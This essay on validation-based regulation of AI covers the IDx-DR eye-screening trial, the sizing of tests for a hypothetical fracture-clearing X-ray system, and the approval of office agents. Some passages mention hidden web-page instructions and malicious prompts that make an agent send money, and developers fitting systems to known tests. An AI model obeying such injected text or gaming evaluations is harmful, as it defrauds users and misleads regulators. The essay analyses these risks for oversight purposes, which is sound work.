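None of these rules requires anyone to explain how the system works. In *Beyond Explainability*, Ken-Dror Feldman and Benoliel (2025) argue that regulators should rely more on validation, which means checking a system's outputs, where an explanation would be impossible or too expensive. They want independent bodies to check systems before and after release, using publicly funded test data. They warn that validation should not become an excuse for opacity, and leave open how far anyone can validate a system that keeps changing.

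### How the rules worked for an eye test

In April 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, the first AI system in any field of medicine to make a diagnosis without a doctor reading the images. It examines photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the eye that can cause blindness. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) describes the test. The company froze the software and tested it on 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care clinics. Clinic staff who had never photographed an eye took the pictures after four hours of training. The trial compared the software's results with the assessments of a specialist reading centre in Wisconsin, which used wider, three-dimensional photographs and additional scans taken by certified photographers.

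The software reached 87.2% sensitivity and 90.7% specificity, above the pass marks of 85% and 82.5% that the company had discussed with FDA beforehand. An almost identical version had reached 97% sensitivity in the laboratory, and Abràmoff and colleagues attributed the difference to the stricter reference standard, the less experienced photographers and a more ordinary mix of patients. The 85% mark was still higher than the sensitivity of ophthalmologists who examined eyes directly in earlier studies, who found only 33%, 34% and 73% of cases by the same standard.

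The trial was less strict than it sounds. It did not show with 95% confidence that the software finds more than 85% of cases, because the confidence interval for sensitivity started at 81.8%. Another 40 people had no usable verdict from the reading centre. If the software had been wrong about all of them, its sensitivity would have been 80.7%. Publishing that worst case was good practice, because hard cases can otherwise drop out of a score unnoticed.

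FDA limited the permission to one camera and to adults with diabetes who had not already been diagnosed with retinopathy, according to its *De Novo Summary (DEN180001)*. If the software cannot produce a result, the clinic must retest the patient or refer them to a specialist. This matters because the software rejected the photographs of 33 people whom the reading centre could grade, and ten of them had the disease. It wrongly cleared 25 other people with the disease, so sending the rejected patients home would have raised missed cases by 40%.

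The company also had to write down which changes would need a new FDA review, according to Innolitics' *IDx-DR*. It later tested two changes in different ways. For an updated version cleared in 2022, it reran the software on stored data from the original trial (Innolitics' *IDx-DR v2.3*). For a cheaper handheld camera that takes one picture of each eye instead of two, it recruited new patients at eight clinics (*Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system*). The new study is better evidence, since the company already knew how its software performed on the old images. However, it registered its plan for the new study on 29 March 2023, 26 days after recruitment began.

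### An AI that clears X-rays

Suppose a company wants emergency departments to use software that examines X-rays of injured arms and legs and clears some as fracture-free. Cleared patients go home without a radiologist looking at their X-rays. A radiologist reads the rest, as before. The company claims, with 95% confidence, that the software clears no more than 2% of X-rays that show a fracture.

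If the test allows no misses, the company needs enough fractures that software with a miss rate of exactly 2% would get through only 5% of the time:

0.98ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n = 149

The 3/p rule approximates the exact figure of 149. Only patients with fractures count towards it, because the test measures how often the software misses a fracture. If 5% of patients have one, the company needs about 149 / 0.05 = 2,980 patients to expect 149 with fractures. By chance, roughly half of groups that size will include fewer than 149, so the company should plan for about 3,400 patients or keep recruiting until 149 have fractures.

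A single miss means the test has failed. If the company wants room for one, it has to plan a larger test from the start. The number of fractures must then satisfy

0.98ⁿ + n × 0.02 × 0.98ⁿ⁻¹ ≤ 0.05

where the second term is the chance of exactly one miss. The answer is 236 fractures, or 4,720 patients.

| Misses the plan allows | Fractures needed | Patients needed | Chance of passing if the true miss rate is 0.5% |
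|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 149 | 2,980 | 47% |
| 1 | 236 | 4,720 | 67% |
| 2 | 313 | 6,260 | 79% |
| 5 | 523 | 10,460 | 95% |

If the company planned for 149 fractures, saw one miss and then extended the test to 236, software with a miss rate of 2% would pass about 7.5% of the time instead of 5%. The last column shows why a company with a good product might pay for a larger test. Software with a quarter of the miss rate the claim allows would fail the smallest test more than half the time.

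Software that never clears anyone would pass all these tests, so the regulator needs a second pass mark. The regulator might require the software to clear at least 60% of the X-rays without a fracture. At a hospital with 20,000 such patients a year, the software would clear 11,400 people who have no fracture and, at the 2% limit, 20 who do. About 1 in 570 cleared patients would have a missed fracture.

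An average miss rate of 2% can also include dangerous mistakes. A missed broken toe usually means a few more weeks of pain, while a missed hip fracture can leave an elderly person unable to walk. The regulator could exclude hips or demand a miss rate below 0.5% for them, and demonstrating that rate would take 598 hip fractures without a miss.

### Who decides what counts as a fracture?

The radiologist's original report would be the easiest reference, but emergency departments overlook 2% to 9% of fractures on X-rays, according to *The AI implementation gap in trauma radiography*. *Artificial intelligence‐based diagnosis of non‐displaced femoral neck fractures* covers 197 hip fractures in which the broken bone had not shifted. Radiologists missed 15 of them (7.6%) and an AI system missed two (1.0%).

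Suppose the test set relied on radiologists who miss 7.6% of fractures. It would then record 149 of about 161 real fractures. Software that missed the same 12 could still get a perfect score, despite a true miss rate of 7.6%.

Fractures wrongly recorded in the reference can make good software fail. If one recorded fracture in 100 is really something else, such as an old injury, the chance that all 149 are genuine is only 22%, so software that was always right would fail the test about 78% of the time. To check a 2% limit, the independent body needs a reference with an error rate well below 2%. It could use agreement between several specialists, CT scans for doubtful cases and a follow-up call some weeks later. *Artificial Intelligence in Paediatric and Adolescent Fracture Detection*, a review of 11 studies, rated one of them at high risk of bias because its reference was a single radiologist's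 report.

Few existing products seem close to the 2% limit. The AI system in the hip study missed two of 197 fractures, but supporting a claim of 2% with two misses requires a sample of 313. SimonMed (2026), an American imaging company that took part in a study of the Rayvolve software, reports a sensitivity of 97.4% across 195,706 examinations. That is a miss rate of 2.6%, which a larger sample would not lower. Two other products, BoneView and RBfracture, missed 10.7% and 12.8% of injuries in *Comparative accuracy of two commercial AI algorithms for musculoskeletal trauma detection*. These figures come from software set up to help doctors find fractures. A version that cleared only the most obviously normal X-rays would miss fewer fractures but send more patients to a radiologist.

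The company could also require two programs to agree before an X-ray is cleared. As with pairs of toxicity models, this helps only if their mistakes differ. If the errors of BoneView and RBfracture were independent, the pair would miss 1.4% of injuries, which is within the limit. But both had more trouble with subtle injuries, and at worst the pair would miss 10.7%. The regulator should therefore test the pair as one system.

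### What the approval would say

If the software met both pass marks, the approval might read:

- Version 3.1 may clear X-rays of arm and leg injuries, except hips, in adults at emergency departments that use one of the listed X-ray machines.
- In a test on 4,720 patients at six hospitals, whose cases the company had never seen, it missed one of 236 fractures. This supports a miss rate below 2%, with 95% confidence, for similar patients.
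- Any X-ray that is blurred, shows a cast or metal implant, or fails to satisfy both programs goes to a radiologist.
- The approval does not cover tumours, infections or any other disease.
- A change to the model, the clearing threshold or the list of machines requires a new test on fresh cases, unless the agreed change plan says otherwise.
- A hospital with 20,000 patients a year must return to full reading by radiologists if it learns of 17 missed fractures within 12 months.

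The last figure assumes that half of the patients with a missed fracture come back and get the right diagnosis. A hospital at the 2% limit would then learn of about ten missed fractures a year, and would reach the trigger of 17 by chance in about 3% of years. If the true miss rate rose to 5%, it would learn of about 25 a year and reach the trigger in about 96% of years. Radiologists would also have to reread some cleared X-rays to check the assumption. Rereading could not replace the trigger, because checking one in 20 cleared X-rays would find only about one missed fracture a year at the limit.

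A mammography system approved in Europe works in a similar way. In September 2026 the Berlin company Vara announced EU certification for software that reports clearly normal mammograms with no radiologist reading them. Vara tracks cancer detection, recall rates, equipment and other signals at each site, and its monitoring system returns the site to full human reading when these signals move outside set limits. Vara does not give the limits in its announcement, so outsiders cannot judge how quickly the system would react.

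Preset triggers are more dependable than a promise to do further studies. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) cites a review of the follow-up studies companies had promised for drugs the FDA approved in 2008. Five years later, the companies had fulfilled 26 of 85 commitments.

### The same rules for a general-purpose agent

Suppose a company asks the regulator to approve an AI agent for general office use. The agent reads email, browses the web, writes code and makes payments.

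Even stating the claim is a problem for an office agent. "Misses at most 2% of fractures" refers to a share of something countable, but nobody can list the tasks that office workers will give the agent or say how often each will come up, so the independent body cannot draw a representative sample. The company also can't easily tell the agent to hand over unfamiliar cases, because an ordinary request can become unfamiliar partway through, for example when a web page the agent opens contains hidden instructions.

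AI testing also has no equivalent of a CT scan to settle whether each result is correct. Some tasks have a checkable result, such as a payment of the right amount to the right account, but competent graders will disagree about others, such as answering an angry customer. In Caban's survey of 55 papers on evaluating agents, 26 reported no measure of how far graders agreed beyond chance. Caban proposes that deployment decisions should not rely on a score unless the graders' agreement reaches 0.80, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

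Many tests of agents also use a language model to play the customer. In one study that Caban cites, an agent's success rate varied by up to nine percentage points depending on which model played the customer. The same agent could pass an 80% mark with one simulated customer and fail it with another.

Test questions also leak more easily than in the X-ray case. An independent body can run a frozen X-ray program on its own computers, but many agents run only on the developer's servers, so testing them means sending the questions to the company that must not see them. If a model has seen 30% of the questions in training and answers all of those correctly, but solves only 60% of new ones, it will score 72% instead of 60%.

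The testing would not keep up with updates. Every few weeks, a developer may change the model, its instructions or the tools it can use, and the websites it visits change without notice. The regulator could ban updates to the agent, but known security holes would then go unfixed.

The most important difference is that some users will try to make the agent fail. Suppose one malicious prompt in 10,000 gets it to send money to a stranger. A test with 3,000 such prompts would find no failure about 74% of the time, and a regulator might then conclude that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000. That would be correct, but a criminal with a script could try 100,000 prompts, expect about ten to work, and reuse or sell those. The failure rate on random prompts does not measure this risk, because an attacker needs only one prompt that works. This problem hardly arises with X-rays, since patients gain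 nothing from hiding a fracture.

### Where the comparison with toxicology breaks down

Several of the eight rules worked in toxicology because of advantages that AI regulators often lack. A molecule has the same properties whether or not a regulator is testing it, and it does not change after approval. A toxicity model answers one question, and a person decides what to do with the answer, but an AI agent can take an action, such as making a payment, before anyone reviews it.

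A drug company in doubt about an impurity can also pay for an Ames test, but no laboratory test can settle whether an AI agent is safe. If a toxicity model wrongly clears an impurity, the harm is limited to people who take that medicine, whereas a fault in a popular agent reaches all its users at once.

The blind test of toxicity models also relied on a confidential collection of results that Japan had built up over decades. Nobody has collected agent failures in a common format for nearly that long. Incident reports could eventually become such a collection, but the laws that require them are new and cover only serious incidents.

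Testers can copy an AI system, run it thousands of times and change one detail at a time, whereas toxicologists cannot give the same person the same dose twice with nothing else changed. This makes it easier to search for failures in AI systems, but it does not show how often users will encounter each one.

### Verification Coverage

Konrad and colleagues, who oppose making an explanation the condition for approval, offer a standard called Verification Coverage in its place. It has six components, which Konrad and colleagues would publish next to a system's capability scores:

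- how much of its real use falls within the authorised domain
- whether somebody can check its outputs
- whether monitoring would detect failures and gradual decline after release
- who is responsible for it
- whether people affected by a decision can get reasons and appeal
- what would lead to its withdrawal, and who would decide.

Each component scores 1 if it is present and well enough documented, and 0 if not. The lowest score decides:

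VC = min(v₁, v₂, …, v₆)

Suppose a company's hiring software has five of the six elements and lacks only a procedure for withdrawing it. Its average score would be 83%, but its minimum would be 0, so an authority that required all six would refuse to authorise it. The OECD's framework for toxicity predictions uses similar logic, but it lets the assessor give an element less weight when a mistake would matter less.

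Konrad and colleagues also rated the rules in five fields as high, medium or low on each component. They rated medicine and credit low on monitoring, employment low on withdrawal, self-driving vehicles low on appeals by people such as pedestrians, and criminal justice low on four of the six components. If a low rating counted as 0, none of these fields' rules would be enough for authorisation, which shows how strict the minimum rule would be if a regulator enforced it. That wouldn't justify withdrawing every product in these fields, because a careful hospital, for example, can do more than the law requires.

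The standard includes two things missing from the eight rules, a responsible person and a right of appeal. Both would improve the X-ray approval. The right of appeal, for example, would let a cleared patient who is still in pain insist on a radiologist. But Verification Coverage has no pass marks. Software that misses 10% of fractures could score 1 on every component if the company documented its checks and monitoring well. Konrad and colleagues accept that a full score only allows an authority to consider a system, so regulators would still need a performance test alongside the standard.

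For a general-purpose agent, Konrad and colleagues would approve particular deployments instead of the model, and make anyone who integrates it into a sensitive process responsible for checking it. Where nobody can check the outputs, the agent could advise a named person but not act alone. This avoids the impossible task of approving every use at once. It doesn't stop people from using an agent approved for drafting letters to decide on loans, and they concede that openly available models make enforcement harder.

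### Why drug-style approval fits frontier AI poorly

Carpenter, a Harvard political scientist who has written a history of the FDA, and Ezell examined the popular proposal for an "FDA for AI". They define approval regulation as compulsory testing plus a regulator's power to veto the next step, such as a sale. The veto makes companies test more than they otherwise would. A drug company also has reason to stay on good terms with the regulator, because its profits depend on future approvals.

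Drug approval depends on conditions that took decades to develop. The product is a specific molecule, and the regulator knows which company is responsible for it. The main harms a drug can do are familiar, and doctors can measure them. A company needs the FDA's permission before it starts a trial, so it can hardly run one in secret. Insurers and pharmacies make it hard to sell an unapproved drug on a large scale.

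Carpenter and Ezell find that frontier models meet few of these conditions. Other companies can retrain a model or connect it to new tools, and it may then be unclear whether it is still the product that the regulator approved. A check just before sale may also come too late. A failed drug can do no harm if it is never sold, but thieves could copy and use a model that its developer never released. Testers also mostly look for dangers they have already imagined. For example, financial regulators ran stress tests before the 2008 crisis but did not include a severe enough fall in house prices.

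They consider two of these problems the most serious: regulators would struggle to enforce testing and limits on development, and there are no established indicators of catastrophic risk. Carpenter's earlier essay, *Approval Regulation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2024), suggested that imagining possible disasters may matter at least as much as assigning them probabilities.

Carpenter and Ezell leave open the possibility of approval regulation for AI. American drug law began in 1906 with the power to remove products already on sale. It added review before sale in the 1930s and required proof of effectiveness from 1962. AI regulation could develop similarly, starting with registration and incident reports. Training a frontier model also takes so much computing power that data centre operators might notice an undeclared project.

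Some of the obstacles have shrunk since 2024. The European Commission can now demand access to the largest models, and outside evaluators see more of OpenAI's internal testing. But a regulator with full access to a model would still lack a reliable measure of how likely that model is to contribute to a catastrophe. Drug regulators learned many of their warning signs from patients who came to harm, and Carpenter and Ezell point out that the worst AI disasters might leave no chance to recover and learn.

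### Do strict rules keep useful systems from patients?

Companies that sell medical AI often object that regulation delays products that would help people. The Australian company Harrison.ai argues this in *Closing the AI Innovation Gap*, which contrasts radiologists in Sydney, London or Hong Kong who could use its kind of software with those in Chicago or Houston who work without it. The company has a commercial interest, but delay can do real harm. TechRepublic's *AI Can Now Clear Some Mammograms Without a Radiologist’s Review* (2026) reports that in PRAIM, a German study of 461,818 women, screening with Vara's AI found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without it. If the software caused the whole difference, a country that screens a million women a year would find about 1,000 fewer cancers for each year it waited.

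PRAIM was not randomised, however, and it tested AI that helped radiologists rather than replaced them. It supports approving the assistant quickly, but is much weaker evidence for letting software clear mammograms alone. If regulators treated these uses as separate claims, the assistant could reach patients while the company collected evidence for the other use.

The test need not take long. A hospital that X-rays 20,000 injured patients a year would reach 2,980 in under eight weeks and 10,460, the number needed for the largest test, in about six months. Several hospitals together would be faster. Preparing an accurate reference could take longer than recruiting the patients, but that work would also help test the next company's product.

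The objection is stronger where the harm is very rare and very serious, because the required number of failure-free trials is impossible to reach. A regulator who insisted on that number anyway would in effect be banning the product, and should justify the decision as a ban.

### Do fixed tests teach developers to pass the test?

If approval depends on a known test, developers will work to improve their score on it. This is desirable when the test closely matches the real job. To do better on fresh X-rays from ordinary patients, for example, software has to get better at recognising fractures. But a developer could instead fit its software to the particular test cases, so the cases must change as well as stay secret. If the independent body told a company which fractures its software had missed, the company could train on those and resubmit. The body should therefore report only the overall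 result and retire any cases it reveals, much as the Japanese institute used new chemicals in each round of its toxicity challenge.

The Medical Imaging and Data Resource Center, a publicly funded American project, already holds data back in this way. It assigns about 80% of patients to a public collection and 20% to a closed one, balanced by age, sex, race and other characteristics (*Longitudinal assessment of demographic representativeness*). Researchers can use the public part to build software, and the closed part is for unbiased testing, including for regulatory approval (*MIDRC-MetricTree*). *Data-hugging shields proprietary AI models from research that could disprove them* calls for a few large open datasets as well as independent testing platforms. Open data let outsiders check a company's claims, but they cannot serve as the approval test, because any developer can train on them.

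Optimisation does more damage when the test measures only a stand-in for what people want. Suppose a regulator scores office agents on how often they ask permission before making a payment. A developer could get a perfect score by making the agent ask about everything, including trivial steps. Users would soon start clicking "yes" without reading, and fraudulent payments would get through more easily. A second measure, such as the number of unnecessary requests, would discourage this, just as requiring the X-ray software to clear 60% of normal images stops it from referring everyone. The regulator could also insert simulated fraudulent payments into ordinary use and count how many the users approve, which is closer to what it wants to know.
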